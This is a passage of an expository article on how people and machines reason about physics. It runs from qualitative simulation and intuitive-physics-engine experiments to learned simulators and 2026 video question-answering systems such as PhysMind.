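Kuipers and other researchers had hoped to prove that every predicted behaviour was also possible, but he found a counterexample in a block sliding back and forth on a spring without friction. Suppose the block starts at the middle of its path, moving at some speed. QSIM correctly predicts that it will slow down, stop, come back, overshoot and return. But as the block nears the middle again, the constraints don't determine whether it regains its original speed before, after or exactly when it gets there. QSIM therefore predicts three behaviours, in which the swings grow, shrink or stay the same size. Only the last is possible, because a frictionless spring neither gains nor loses energy. The same ambiguity recurs on every cycle, so QSIM also predicts swings that grow for a while and then shrink.

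Researchers call such predictions spurious behaviours. Brown and de Kleer's stricter test fails because no spring that fits the constraints behaves in these ways. A numerical simulation avoids the problem because the exact position and speed determine the energy, whereas "positive and rising" fits many energies. Going back to plain signs (+, 0 and −) doesn't help, because the program then avoids the wrong answers only by being unable to distinguish growing, shrinking and steady swings.

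If the modeller adds conservation of energy as an explicit constraint, QSIM finds the one correct behaviour. Kuipers pointed out that it was unclear how a program could derive such a constraint for any given mechanism. Researchers instead developed further filters, some based on energy and others on how sharply a quantity is curving. In an example from Kuipers's 2000 lecture slides, *Models and Simulation for Monitoring and Control*, one filter cuts 13 predicted behaviours to seven, and another cuts those to one. Kuipers also asks in the slides whether some set of filters could leave only real behaviours in every case.

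Cem Say and Levent Akın proved in 2003 that any simulator that uses QSIM's language and never misses a real behaviour will predict spurious ones for some models. Such a simulator can discard a behaviour only if it can establish that the behaviour is impossible, which is an undecidable problem for some models, meaning that no algorithm can always solve it. Yılmaz and Say (2006), in *Causes of Ineradicable Spurious Predictions in Qualitative Simulation*, looked for a simpler language without this limitation, but found that it remains even with much smaller sets of constraints. Taşdemir and Say, in *Provably Spurious Qualitative Simulation Predictions That Just Won’t Go Away*, showed that no single simulator can remove every spurious behaviour that is provably impossible.

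These proofs concern the worst case, and QSIM predicts no spurious behaviours for the bath. In practice, the number of predictions can be as much of a problem. Suppose the bath drains into a second bath with its own drain, and both start empty. The net flow into the lower bath rises to a peak. De Jong shows that QSIM then predicts three continuations, in which the net flow falls, stays level or starts rising again. If each outflow is proportional to the amount of water in its bath, the net flow can only fall. A large model can branch like this many times, and the number of next states can grow exponentially with the number of quantities.

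Sacks and Doyle (1992), in *Prolegomena to Any Future Qualitative Physics*, made a broader objection. They judged the field by how well it automated expert reasoning, and argued that standard mathematics could already handle the systems the field had studied. This objection is serious for qualitative physics as an engineering tool, but has less force against the original aim of modelling common sense, since most people can predict what a bath will do without solving a differential equation. That aim had faded, however; according to de Jong, the early papers took human reasoning as their reference, while later ones were more concerned with mathematical foundations. Interest in qualitative simulation declined somewhat after the early 1990s, and researchers increasingly combined it with rough numerical information.

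### Uses

The method suits fault diagnosis because engineers rarely have exact figures for a broken machine. If the water pressure in a pump is too low, a program can simulate the pump with a leaking pipe and check whether any predicted behaviour matches the readings. If none does, the engineer can rule out that leak, provided the model is right, because the simulation is guaranteed to include every behaviour the real system could show. A spurious behaviour that matches the readings can keep the wrong fault under consideration, but it can't cause the real fault to be ruled out.

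Exact figures are also scarce in medicine, and Kuipers worked mainly on physiology. One of his models described the balance of fluid between the blood and the surrounding tissue with 16 quantities and 14 constraints. QSIM predicted a single path back to equilibrium after a disturbance, taking about a second on a 1980s computer. Biologists and ecologists have also used qualitative models where they know which way one quantity affects another but not by how much.

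In teaching, the explanation matters as much as the prediction. Engineering students use CyclePad, a program built by Forbus's group, to design power plants and refrigerators. It explains its conclusions and points out contradictory assumptions. In DynaLearn, developed by a group of European universities, students build their own qualitative models and run them to see what follows.

All these systems need somebody to choose the quantities and constraints. Crawford (1990), working with Adam Farquhar and Kuipers, automated part of this job with a program called QPC. It takes a scenario described in terms of Forbus's processes and produces the equations for QSIM. A person still has to describe the scenario and write the library of processes.

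Sketches offer another way to describe a scene. In CogSketch, from Forbus's group at Northwestern University, a user draws and labels objects, and the program works out qualitative relations such as which objects touch and which lie inside others. These relations supply some of the spatial information that models like that of the bath leave out, but many everyday judgements need more. For example, whether a lopsided stack of cups stays up depends on where its weight lies relative to its base, and moving a cup a few centimetres can topple the stack without changing which cup is on top of which.

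## Physical judgement as approximate simulation

People can usually tell at a glance whether a lopsided stack of cups looks safe, even though they don't know the cups' exact positions and weights. Battaglia, Hamrick and Tenenbaum (2013), in *Simulation as an engine of physical scene understanding*, explain this ability with an "intuitive physics engine". A physics engine is the software in a video game that works out how objects fall, slide and collide. They hypothesize that the mind has something similar, and that people judge a scene by running a few rough simulations of it, each from a slightly different starting point.

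The psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed in 1943 that the brain builds small models of the world and runs them to see what would happen, much as engineers test a bridge design before building it. Earlier AI systems described such models qualitatively, an approach that Battaglia and colleagues think suits deliberate problem-solving better than judgements made at a glance.

### Running a scene forward

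A simulation moves a scene forward in small steps of time. For a falling cup, the program needs only the height x, the upward velocity v and the length of a step, Δ. At each step it calculates

new height = x + vΔ

new velocity = v − gΔ

Suppose the cup falls from a table 0.75 metres high and each step lasts a tenth of a second. The calculated heights are 0.75, 0.75, 0.65, 0.46 and 0.16 metres, and the next is below the floor, so the cup lands between 0.4 and 0.5 seconds after it leaves the table. The exact answer is 0.39 seconds. Steps of a hundredth of a second put the landing between 0.39 and 0.40 seconds, but take about ten times as much computation.

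The intuitive physics engine adds uncertainty to this procedure:

1. It estimates where the objects are and what they are like, then draws several versions of the scene that differ from the estimate by small random errors.
2. It runs the physics forward from each version.
3. It averages the outcomes to answer the question, for example by taking the share of blocks that fell.

In the simplest case, a block of width 1 sticks out over the edge of a table. It stays up if the overhang is less than 0.5, because its centre is then still above the table. Suppose an observer sees an overhang of 0.45, and the errors in the estimate are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1. The tipping point is then (0.5 − 0.45) / 0.1 = 0.5 standard deviations above the estimate, so the block falls in about 31 percent of simulations. If the overhang really is 0.45, the block is stable, and a simulation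 without noise would never have it fall.

The same calculation explains why some stable structures look as if they must collapse, an illusion that rock-balancing artists rely on. Suppose that a tower has three joints as precarious as this one and, for simplicity, that the errors at each joint are independent. All three joints hold in only 0.69³, or 33 percent, of the simulations. The other two-thirds end in collapse, though the real tower stands.

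### The block-tower experiments

Battaglia and colleagues built their model from an existing physics engine, the Open Dynamics Engine. In the first experiment, 13 people looked at 60 computer-drawn towers of ten blocks, saw each tower six times, and rated on a seven-point scale whether it would fall. The model had two noise settings. The first, σ, is the typical error in a block's perceived position, and the second, φ, is the strength of a small push that the observer allows for, such as a breeze or a vibration. The model fitted the ratings best when σ was 0.2, or 20 percent of a block's shorter side, and φ was also 0.2, about the strength of a light tap.

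With these settings, the correlation between the model's predictions and people's average ratings was 0.92, where 1 would be a perfect match. Without noise, it was only 0.64. The noise-free simulation gives the correct answer, but people disagreed with it on about a third of the towers. They rated one stable tower among the most likely to fall, as the noisy model predicted.

A model with adjustable settings can fit one experiment by luck, so the later experiments are a better test. The researchers kept σ at 0.2 and changed the task. They asked which way a tower would fall, made some blocks ten times as heavy as others, or asked people to imagine a bump to a table covered in red and yellow blocks and say which colour would mostly end up on the floor. For the bumped table they increased φ, and some of the tables had raised obstacles along the edges. In each task they compared the full model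 with a version that left something out:

| Judgement | Full model | Reduced model | What the reduced model left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will the tower fall? | 0.92 | 0.64 | Noise |
| Which way will it fall? | 0.80 | 0.61 | Noise |
| Will it fall, with heavy and light blocks? | 0.80 | 0.63 | Differences in weight |
| Which way, with heavy and light blocks? | 0.78 | 0.41 | Differences in weight |
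| Which colour falls off, bump from any side? | 0.89 | 0.68 | Obstacles |
| Which colour falls off, bump from a marked side? | 0.86 | 0.64 | Obstacles |

*Correlations with people's average judgements, from Battaglia and colleagues.*

In the second task, people's average answer was within 45 degrees of the model's for 89 percent of the towers, compared with 25 percent expected from random directions. One comparison, in which an arrow showed where the bump would come from, was inconclusive because a model that ignored the arrow did almost as well (0.82) as one that used it (0.86).

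People seem to run only a few simulations for each judgement. Their ratings of the same tower varied between viewings about as much as if each rating were an average of three to seven simulations. An average of many simulations would hardly vary. In the example of the overhanging block, someone who runs five simulations will see the block fall in none of them about 16 percent of the time.

The researchers also tested whether people could be using visible features, such as a tower's height, without simulating anything. In every experiment, combinations of such features predicted people's judgements less well than the model did. This counts against the features they tried, though another combination might do better. The model also had an advantage over people, because it was given every block's true position, with noise added, and did not have to find the blocks in an image.

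Davis and Marcus (2015), in *The Scope and Limits of Simulation in Cognitive Models*, object that people's answers alone can't show how they reached them. A formula and a step-by-step simulation give the same path for a falling ball, so people who predict that path could be using either. Older studies also measured response times and eye movements. In one, people who imagined two gears turning took longer when the gears had further to turn, as expected if they were simulating the motion. In another, people studying a diagram of pulleys seemed to follow the motion from part to part. A simulation of a collapsing tower can't go one part at a time, because all the blocks affect one another at once.

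### Working back from the outcome

A simulation can also help an observer infer unseen properties, such as weight. The observer runs the simulation with different weights and keeps those that produce something like what happened.

Suppose a ball rolling at 1 metre per second hits a resting ball head-on and no energy is lost. If the balls weigh the same, the second ball leaves at 1 metre per second. If the first is twice as heavy, the second leaves at 1.33 metres per second, and if it is three times as heavy, at 1.5. An observer who sees the second ball leave at about 1.3 metres per second should conclude that the first is about twice as heavy. But the speeds for different weights are close together, so a small error in judging speed causes a large error in judging weight.

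In 2013, Sanborn, Mansinghka and Griffiths found that a model combining Newton's laws with noisy perception fitted people's judgements about colliding balls, including which ball was heavier. Psychologists had previously attributed people's mistakes in this task to crude rules of thumb. Davis and Marcus accept that noise can explain these mistakes, but say that it explains few others.

### Shortcuts from video games

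Game engines have to produce believable motion in real time on cheap hardware, so their programmers take shortcuts. Ullman, Spelke and colleagues (2017), in *Mind Games*, suggest that the mind evolved under similar pressure and may use some of the same shortcuts. One is to stop calculating the motion of an object at rest until something hits it or its support moves. Programmers call such an object "asleep". This could explain the result of the pulley study, since motion would pass along the system as each part woke the next.

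Another shortcut is to store two shapes for each object, a detailed one to draw on the screen and a simple one, such as a box, to detect collisions. Ullman and colleagues use the simple shape to explain why infants misjudge lopsided objects until they are about a year old. If an engine treats an L-shaped block as a solid box, it puts the centre of mass in the wrong place and wrongly predicts that the block will stay on a ledge. Adults make a similar mistake about roly-poly toys, which stand up again after someone pushes them over. The toy has a weight hidden in its base, but an engine that treats the weight as evenly spread predicts that the toy will stay down.

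These explanations are plausible but came after the findings. Other psychologists explain the same development as infants learning a series of rules, such as "if less than half of it is supported, it falls". Ullman and colleagues don't claim that every part of a game engine has a counterpart in the mind, or that people use simulation for all physical reasoning.

### Curved tubes and dropped objects

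People make some mistakes that no amount of noise in perception seems to explain. In studies that began around 1980, Michael McCloskey, Alfonso Caramazza and their colleagues showed people a drawing of a spiral tube lying flat and asked them to draw the path of a ball after it left the tube. The ball continues straight in the direction it was moving at the exit, but many people, including physics students, drew a path that kept curving.

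Many people also think that an object dropped by a moving carrier falls straight down, though it keeps its forward speed. A cup dropped from a height of 1 metre by someone walking at 1.4 metres per second takes 0.45 seconds to fall and lands about 63 centimetres further on. McCloskey and Caramazza concluded that people hold a theory of motion older than Newton's, in which a moving object carries an "impetus" that keeps it moving the way it was. An engine that applied Newton's laws to a noisy view of the tube would make errors to both sides of the straight path rather than consistently predict a curve.

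Supporters of simulation reply that these mistakes come from the way researchers asked the question. In a study by Smith, Battaglia and Vul (2013), people predicted where a pendulum's weight would go if someone cut the string in mid-swing. They did very badly when they drew the path, sometimes getting its general shape wrong, but were much more accurate when they placed a bucket to catch the weight. *Different Physical Intuitions Between Tasks, Not Domains* suggests that the same person may have good intuitions about a pendulum for one task and bad ones for another. Battaglia and colleagues add that most people gave the right answer even in the early studies.

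The pendulum result shows that bad drawings don't prove that people lack an accurate engine. But it also makes the hypothesis harder to test. If people use the engine to place a bucket but not to draw a path, researchers have to specify in advance which tasks people use it for, and Davis and Marcus point out that nobody has. They also discuss the balance beam, a plank on a pivot with weights on each side. People systematically misjudge which side will go down. Battaglia and colleagues assume errors in block positions, but those errors don't explain these mistakes. Yet a balance beam is physically a kind of block tower, so the same engine should handle both.

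### Where simulation is wasteful or impossible

A second criticism concerns the limits of simulation in general, whether in a mind or a machine. In *The Scope and Limits of Simulation in Automated Reasoning*, Davis and Marcus describe many everyday conclusions that are easy to reach without simulation. For example, objects in a closed box are still inside after someone shakes it, which follows from the same container rule as the sugar lump example. A simulation could reach the same conclusion, but only with far more work.

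In other cases, the simulation can't start because the information it needs is missing. If an airline loses a locked suitcase and finds it three days later in another city, still locked, the owner can be sure that the shirt packed in it is still there. Nobody could simulate the journey, because nobody knows what happened to the suitcase. Similarly, a program would need to know how eels swim to simulate an eel in a closed tank, but it wouldn't need to know this to conclude that the eel is still there.

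The usual way to deal with missing information is to run many simulations with random variations, but random variation is hard to define for an unknown shape, though easy for a block's position. A program that generates nuts and bolts at random will almost never produce a pair that fits together, so it can't use these samples to estimate how many turns it takes to remove a nut.

A small sample can also miss rare but serious events. Suppose a tool near the edge of a scaffold has a 2 percent chance of falling on the person below. Most people in that position would step aside, yet someone who runs seven simulations, the most that Battaglia and colleagues estimate people use, would see no accident in any of them 87 percent of the time.

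Simulation is also better suited to predicting than to other tasks. Someone who sees water dripping from the bottom of a bucket infers that there is a small hole. A program that can only simulate forward in time would have to try buckets with different kinds of damage until one dripped in the right way. Simulation also requires choosing how to represent objects. A string may be treated as a fixed length in one problem and as a flexible object that tangles in another, and making that choice already requires some understanding of what will happen.

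Existing physics engines make mistakes even on simple problems. When two discs about a millimetre thick collide at 4.5 metres per second, an engine with time steps longer than about a third of a millisecond can miss the collision and let one disc pass through the other. Boeing and Bräunl tested seven engines in 2007, and all seven predicted that three balls dropped exactly on top of one another would form a stable stack.

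Supporters of the intuitive physics engine accept part of this criticism. Battaglia and colleagues found signs that people use rules of thumb when a simulation would take too much time or precision. Ullman and colleagues suggest a shortcut much like the container rule, in which the engine records that a ball is in a box and moves the two together without computing how the ball rattles.

In an experiment by Smith, Dechter, Tenenbaum and Vul (2013), participants watched a ball bounce around a table and predicted whether it would reach a red or a green target first. A noisy simulation fitted most of their answers. But where the layout meant the ball had to pass one target to reach the other, people answered correctly much sooner than the simulation predicted. They had apparently switched from simulating the ball's path to noticing that it didn't matter, which is the kind of reasoning qualitative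 physics describes.

The remaining disagreement is largely about how much physical reasoning depends on simulation. Davis and Marcus grant that simulation works well for predictions when the reasoner has complete information, a good theory and a moderate range of sizes and times. They think these conditions are much more common in psychology experiments than in everyday life, and that any mental physics engine is a small part of a larger system. Simulation models do at least cover more materials than when they wrote. *Modeling human intuitions about liquid flow with particle-based simulation* extends the approach from blocks to liquids, which it represents as collections of particles.

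### The conjunction errors

*Broken Physics* (Ludwin-Peery, Bramley and colleagues, 2020) tested a prediction that should hold however rough the simulations are. If people estimate probabilities by counting simulated outcomes, they should not rate two events together as more likely than one of them alone. Every simulation in which a ball is hit and lands on grass is also one in which it lands on grass, so the first count can't exceed the second. Rating the two events together as more likely is known as the conjunction fallacy, which psychologists had found in judgements about people's jobs and characters but not in physical reasoning.

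Sixty people watched clips, each less than a second long, of a pink ball falling towards a hole in a field while a cannonball flew towards the ball. For one showing of each clip, they judged how likely the pink ball was to end up on the grass. For another, they judged how likely it was that the cannonball would hit the pink ball *and* the pink ball would end up on the grass. On average, they rated the single event 37.4 percent likely and the combination 44.7 percent likely, although a combination can't be more likely than one of its parts. Each person presumably ran new simulations for each question, so chance could make some pairs of answers inconsistent. But chance alone wouldn't lead most participants to rate the combination higher on average, as 72 percent did.

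A second experiment, with 180 people, used three wordings in case some participants had read "and" as "if" or "or". The error was about the same size with all three. A third experiment found differences of 3.7 to 10.1 percentage points in other scenes, including still pictures of block towers. However, *A Generalization Test of Conjunction Errors in Physical Reasoning* reports that the error appeared in some kinds of scene but not in others.

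Bass, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Partial mental simulation explains fallacies in physical reasoning*, reply that people may simulate only the objects that seem relevant. The question about the grass doesn't mention the cannonball, so people sometimes leave it out. Let H be a hit, G a landing on the grass, and s the probability that someone includes the cannonball when the question doesn't mention it. The model's two estimates are

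P(H and G) = P(H) × P(G if H)

P(G) = s × [P(H) × P(G if H) + P(no H) × P(G if no H)] + (1 − s) × P(G if no H)

Suppose the pink ball is directly above the hole. The cannonball hits it with a probability of 0.8, and a hit sends it onto the grass with a probability of 0.6. If it isn't hit, it has only a 0.05 chance of landing there. The probability that the ball is hit and lands on the grass is therefore 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. Someone who always includes the cannonball estimates the probability that the ball lands on the grass as 0.48 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.49, which is consistent. If people include the cannonball only 87 percent of the time, their average estimate is 0.87 × 0.49 + 0.13 × 0.05 = 0.43. This is a conjunction error because it is less than 0.48.

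The model also predicts where the error should disappear. If the pink ball starts above the grass on the far side of the hole, it will probably land on grass with or without a hit, so forgetting the cannonball hardly matters. Bass and colleagues tested 60 people on 15 scenes that varied the starting points and paths. Across all the scenes, people rated the combination an average of 5.9 points lower than the single event, but in the four scenes most like the original ones, they rated it 9 points higher. The best-fitting value of s was 0.87, and the correlation between predicted and actual differences was 0.91.

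This is good evidence that people sometimes leave out the cannonball, but weaker evidence that they simulate the rest. Bass and colleagues took the probabilities on the right-hand side of the equations from people's own ratings, which people could have reached by simulation or by rules. The model also had a typical error of 13 points, larger than the 9-point effect in the original kind of scene, and it predicted few or no conjunction errors at some starting points where people made them. Bass and colleagues suggest that partial simulation might also explain the belief that dropped objects fall straight down, if people leave out the objects' forward speed, but they did not test this.

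In *Limits on Simulation Approaches in Intuitive Physics* (2021), Ludwin-Peery and colleagues extended their criticism beyond conjunction errors. They found that people routinely lose track of which object is which and often predict events in the wrong order. Leaving out an object doesn't obviously explain either mistake, since a simulation that moves forward step by step should keep events in sequence.

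### The debate in 2026

Psychologists have not settled whether people make physical judgements by simulation. *A dedicated mental resource for intuitive physics* (2023) presents evidence that people have a mental resource specifically for physical reasoning, but leaves open whether it runs simulations or applies general rules. In 2026 the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science found no strong consensus between accounts based on simulation and those based on visible features and rules of thumb. Several current accounts combine the two, including those of Smith, Battaglia and Tenenbaum (2023) and of Sosa, Gershman and Ullman (2025).

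An account that combines simulation with other reasoning fits the evidence better than either alone. People predict falling towers much as a noisy simulation does, but they don't need a simulation to know that a shirt is still in a locked suitcase. A combined account also has to explain how people decide, before they know the outcome, whether to simulate and which objects to include, a question Bass and colleagues leave open. Anyone who builds a simulator into a machine has to answer the same question. They must also either write the rules of motion by hand, as game engine programmers do, or have a neural network learn them from examples.

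## Simulators learned from data or built from video

A learned simulator is a neural network trained on examples to compute the next state of a set of objects from their present state. Its designers don't have to write the laws of motion, but they usually decide in advance that the world consists of separate objects that affect one another. Peter Battaglia, who led the block-tower experiments, later took this approach with colleagues at Google DeepMind. In *Interaction Networks for Learning about Objects, Relations and Physics* (Battaglia, Pascanu and colleagues, 2016), they call the result the first general-purpose learnable physics engine.

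### One step of an interaction network

An interaction network contains two smaller networks, F and U. F takes a pair of objects and computes the effect of one on the other. U takes a single object and the sum of the effects on it, and computes what the object does next. For object j, the rule is

eᵢⱼ = F(oᵢ, oⱼ, rᵢⱼ)

new oⱼ = U(oⱼ, Σᵢ eᵢⱼ, xⱼ)

Here o is an object's state, such as its position, velocity and mass. The relation r describes how two objects are connected, for example by a spring of a certain stiffness, and x is any outside influence, such as gravity. The symbol Σᵢ means the program adds up the effects of all objects related to j.

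Suppose a 2-kilogram ball rolling at 1 metre per second hits a 1-kilogram ball at rest, head-on. The balls separate at 0.8 times the speed at which they approached, a ratio called the coefficient of restitution (c). In textbook mechanics, each ball gives the other a push, or impulse, of

J = (1 + c)(v₁ − v₂) / (1/m₁ + 1/m₂) = 1.8 × 1 / (0.5 + 1) = 1.2

A network that had learned this perfectly would carry out the step as follows:

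1. F computes an effect of +1.2 on the light ball and −1.2 on the heavy one.
2. The program adds up the effects on each ball. With only two balls, each sum has one term.
3. U divides each sum by the ball's mass and adds the result to its velocity. The light ball now moves at 0 + 1.2/1 = 1.2 metres per second, and the heavy one at 1 − 1.2/2 = 0.4.
4. The program moves each ball at its new velocity for one time step. If a step lasts a millisecond, the light ball moves 1.2 millimetres and the heavy one 0.4.

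At the next step the balls are moving apart, so F should return zero. A third ball touching the light one would add another term to the light ball's sum. In the real network, each effect is a list of 50 numbers, and after training those numbers may represent something very different from an impulse.

The network applies the same F to every pair of objects and the same U to every object, so it can train on six balls and then run on nine. Battaglia and colleagues trained theirs on a million single steps from a conventional physics engine. On new scenes of balls bouncing in a box, the network's mean squared error in velocity was 0.0020. Assuming that every ball keeps its present velocity gave an error of 0.074, and an ordinary neural network that received all the data as one long list did hardly better, at 0.072. When the researchers removed F, the error rose to 0.074. On scenes with nine balls,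 the network trained on six had an error of 0.004, which was about twice the error of a network trained on nine and about a twentieth of the constant-velocity error.

The model could also simulate thousands of steps by using each prediction as its next input. The results usually looked right, but the balls gradually drifted from their true paths because collisions magnify small errors.

### Water, sand and goop

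*Learning to Simulate Complex Physics with Graph Networks* (Sanchez-Gonzalez, Godwin and colleagues, 2020) applied the same idea to materials by treating them as collections of particles. With thousands of particles, computing an effect for every pair would take too long, so the program links only particles within a fixed distance of each other and redraws the links at every step. It then computes and sums the effects several times before moving any particles. After one round, a particle's encoding reflects its neighbours, and after two it also reflects their neighbours, so a push at one end of a tank can affect water some distance away within a single step.

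The network outputs each particle's acceleration, which is converted into a new velocity and position with simple arithmetic like that for the falling cup. In one version, the network receives the particles' positions relative to one another but not their absolute positions, so what it learns about water in one corner of a tank applies in every other corner. The same design simulated water, sand and a sticky material the researchers call goop, although programmers usually write a separate simulator for each. It also worked on scenes with at least ten times as many particles as the training scenes.

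Long simulations were less accurate because the network had to continue from its own slightly wrong predictions, whereas in training it started from correct states. The researchers added small random errors to the training data so that the network would learn to cope with them. Even so, in one set of water scenes the mean squared error grew from about three billionths for a single step to 0.017 over simulations of 1,000 steps.

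### The step from pixels to objects

Both kinds of network need the location of everything in the scene as input, which no camera can provide directly. *Physion* (Bear et al., 2021) measured how much this matters. Its benchmark contains realistic computer-generated videos of eight kinds of event, including toppling dominoes, rolling objects and cloth draping over things. People and models are shown the beginning of each event and predict whether two marked objects will touch.

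According to *Benchmarks for Physical Reasoning AI*, models that worked from the images scored about 55 to 65 percent if they represented separate objects and about 45 to 55 percent if they did not. The best graph network, which received the true physical state, came within a few percentage points of people. Bear and colleagues concluded that the main bottleneck is extracting a physical description from the images. The comparison favors the graph networks because they had information that no viewer has. But people did slightly better from the videos alone, so the images must contain most of the information needed.

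Two systems from around the same time tackled different halves of this problem. Their designers tested both with violation-of-expectation videos.

The earlier system, ADEPT, learned to find objects but used physics written by people. In *Modeling Expectation Violation in Intuitive Physics with Coarse Probabilistic Object Representations*, Smith, Mei and colleagues (2019) trained a network to describe screens as thin slabs and everything else as rough ellipsoids. This let ADEPT handle unfamiliar objects, but it could not tell if an object changed shape behind a screen.

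Like the intuitive physics engine, ADEPT runs many slightly different versions of the scene forward, and it also gives more weight to those that match the next frame. Its surprise at any moment is −log p, where p is the probability these versions gave to the contents of the frame. With natural logarithms, an observation with a probability of 0.5 has a surprise of 0.7, and one with a probability of 0.001 has a surprise of 6.9. The score for the whole video is the highest surprise at any moment.

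An ordinary engine would fail after an impossible event, because none of its versions would match the video any more. The researchers therefore added a very small chance that an object appears, disappears or changes velocity for no reason. If a cube vanishes behind a screen, a few versions without the cube still match the video, and the tracking continues. ADEPT distinguished impossible videos from possible ones better than chance in all eight scenarios adapted from infant studies, at rates similar to those of adults. None of the models without explicit objects did this.

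PLATO, by contrast, had to learn physics but not how to find or track objects. Piloto, Weinstein and colleagues (2022), in *Intuitive physics learning in a deep-learning model inspired by developmental psychology*, supplied an exact outline of every object in every frame and identified each object from one frame to the next. PLATO encodes each object as 16 numbers and uses an interaction network with a memory to predict those numbers for the next frame. Its training videos showed objects rolling, colliding and stacking, but never the events in the tests.

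For comparison, the researchers built a "flat" model that encoded the whole frame as one list of 128 numbers, the same total as PLATO's eight lists of 16. The flat model's prediction network had about four million more adjustable parameters than PLATO's.

| Concept | PLATO | Flat model |
|---|---|---|
| Continuity: objects don't jump from place to place | 89 | 71 |
| Directional inertia: objects don't change direction without cause | 73 | 69 |
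| Object persistence: objects don't vanish | 68 | 51 |
| Solidity: objects don't pass through one another | 72 | 50 |
| Unchangeableness: objects keep properties such as shape | 66 | 49 |

*Percentage of tests in which the impossible videos caused more surprise, from Piloto and colleagues. Guessing gives 50.*

Representing objects separately clearly helped with four of the concepts. On directional inertia, PLATO's lead over the flat model was small, and the flat model's score varied widely between training runs. In preliminary work, the gap between the two designs was also much smaller when the training videos resembled the tests. The main benefit of representing objects may therefore be that it helps a network generalize to new events. PLATO generalized to ADEPT's videos without retraining, including a version of Baillargeon's rotating screen, on which it scored 79 or 97 percent depending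 on whether the video ended after the first swing.

PLATO learned quickly, averaging 75 percent after the equivalent of 28 hours of video. Without training it showed no surprise effect, so the outlines alone can't explain its success. But it never had to work out where one object ends and another begins, which leaves open how much a learner needs to have built in.

### Questions about collisions

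CLEVRER, a benchmark that Kexin Yi and colleagues released in 2019, contains questions about five-second computer-generated videos of simple objects sliding and colliding on a flat surface. Explanatory questions are about which earlier events were responsible for a later one, perhaps through a chain of collisions. Predictive questions are about what will happen after the video ends, and counterfactual questions are about what would have happened without one of the objects.

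In *PhysMind*, Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested a range of models on 1,000 of these videos. A model gets a question right only if it judges every answer option correctly, so random guessing scores only 11 percent. One of the models was Google's Gemini 3 Flash, a vision-language model, meaning that it takes images or video together with text and answers in text. It scored 19 percent without seeing the videos, which means the wording gives away some answers, and 34 percent with them.

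One way to improve such a model is to give it a simulation of the scene. This requires finding quantities that the camera doesn't show, such as friction. To find these quantities, LLMPhy, which Cherian and colleagues published in 2026, combines a language model with an existing physics engine. It tries different values and uses the error in each simulated path to guide the next attempt.

### PhysMind

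PhysMind, which researchers at Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong released in August 2026, reconstructs the whole scene before it considers any question. It needs no training on the benchmark and works in four stages:

1. Specialised programs outline each object, estimate its distance from the camera, reconstruct its shape in three dimensions, and track its position and orientation. Gemini 3 Flash labels the objects and judges such things as whether they all move on one surface.
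2. PhysMind adjusts the starting velocities, friction, mass ratios and bounciness until the calculated paths match the tracked ones.
3. Gemini reads the question and chooses what to do with the simulation. It can look up when two objects touched, continue the motion past the end of the video, or remove an object and run the scene again.
4. Gemini answers from the resulting record of paths and collisions.

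The second stage often needs little more than school physics. If a block slows from 1 to 0.8 metres per second in 0.2 seconds, its deceleration is 1 metre per second squared. Dividing that by g gives a friction coefficient of about 0.1. Starting from 1 metre per second, the block will stop after 1 second, having slid half a metre.

PhysMind models collisions with the impulse formula from the two-ball example, so it can recover only the ratio of two masses. Doubling both masses doubles the impulse and leaves the velocities after the collision unchanged. If two objects never touch, directly or through others, the video contains no evidence of their relative mass, and PhysMind can only estimate it from their appearance.

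In the table, GPT-5.5 is a vision-language model that OpenAI released earlier in 2026, and Asking the World is a successor to PhysMind.

| CLEVRER questions | Random guessing | Gemini 3 Flash alone | GPT-5.5 | PhysMind | Asking the World |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanatory | 7.2 | 50.3 | 77.2 | 77.0 | 83.9 |
| Predictive | 25.4 | 42.7 | 85.7 | 67.0 | 88.6 |
| Counterfactual | 9.8 | 16.6 | 51.3 | 70.6 | 75.2 |
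| Overall | 11.3 | 34.3 | 67.2 | 72.6 | 80.8 |

*Percentage of questions with every option correct.*

The fairest comparison is between PhysMind and Gemini 3 Flash alone, because both use the same model and the same video. Adding the simulation more than doubles the overall score and quadruples the score on counterfactual questions. GPT-5.5 received only eight still frames from each video and might have done better with the full recording, but PhysMind cost about a sixth as much per question in model fees.

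An experiment on 100 of the videos helps explain why PhysMind leads on counterfactuals but trails GPT-5.5 on prediction. When Gemini had the reconstructed paths but could not run the simulation, its counterfactual score fell from 71.9 to 16.2 percent, while its predictive score rose from 60.0 to 61.4 percent, a difference of one correct answer. A model can often predict what comes next by extending the motion it has just seen. But if a counterfactual question removes a ball that knocked another off course, the video does not show where the second ball would have gone.

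### Where the reconstruction fails

Yang and colleagues traced each of the 117 wrong answers on those 100 videos to the earliest visible mistake. About 32 percent began with errors in finding or tracking the objects, and 28 percent with errors in fitting the motion, such as a collision at the wrong time. Another 20 percent came from small errors in an object's path that later turned a hit into a miss or a miss into a hit, and 13 percent involved objects that were barely in view. Gemini rarely answered incorrectly when the simulation was correct.

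PhysMind gains much less on Physion++, a successor to Physion that tests whether a model can infer hidden properties. In one type of scene, a ball hits an object, and the object's response reveals how heavy it is. A curtain then hides the scene while the objects move to new positions. When the curtain lifts, the model has to predict whether two of the objects will touch, which depends on the weight. On 384 trials, which also covered friction and bounciness, PhysMind scored 59.6 percent, compared with 51.6 for Gemini 3 Flash alone and 58.1 for GPT-5.5, which got six fewer trials right than PhysMind.

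Some of these trials form minimal pairs, in which the objects start the prediction phase in the same places but a difference in the hidden property reverses the answer. PhysMind got both trials right in 27 percent of pairs. Random guessing would average 25 percent, so this is very little evidence that PhysMind can infer hidden properties and apply them in a new arrangement.

PhysMind's physics is also narrow. Objects fly freely or slide in straight lines with constant friction, and they interact only by colliding in pairs. It cannot represent liquids or cloth.

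### Choosing the physics to suit the scene

*Asking the World* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) removed some of these limits a month later. Its system, which has the same name, also uses Gemini 3 Flash, but it simulates soft objects, cloth, ropes and liquids as well as rigid objects. The model chooses how to represent each object and can revise that choice. In one case, it first treated an object as rigid, then switched to a soft representation when the video showed the object deforming.

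To fit the hidden quantities, the system tries a batch of values, keeps those whose simulated motion best matches the video, and draws the next batch from around them. Replacing this search with the same number of random tries cut the score on 100 CLEVRER videos from 83 to 43 percent. Tracking data helped Gemini much less than a simulation did. Gemini scored 35 percent given only these videos, 42 percent with the tracked shapes and paths, and 75 percent with a simulation that it could build only once. Letting it revise the simulation raised the score to 82 percent.

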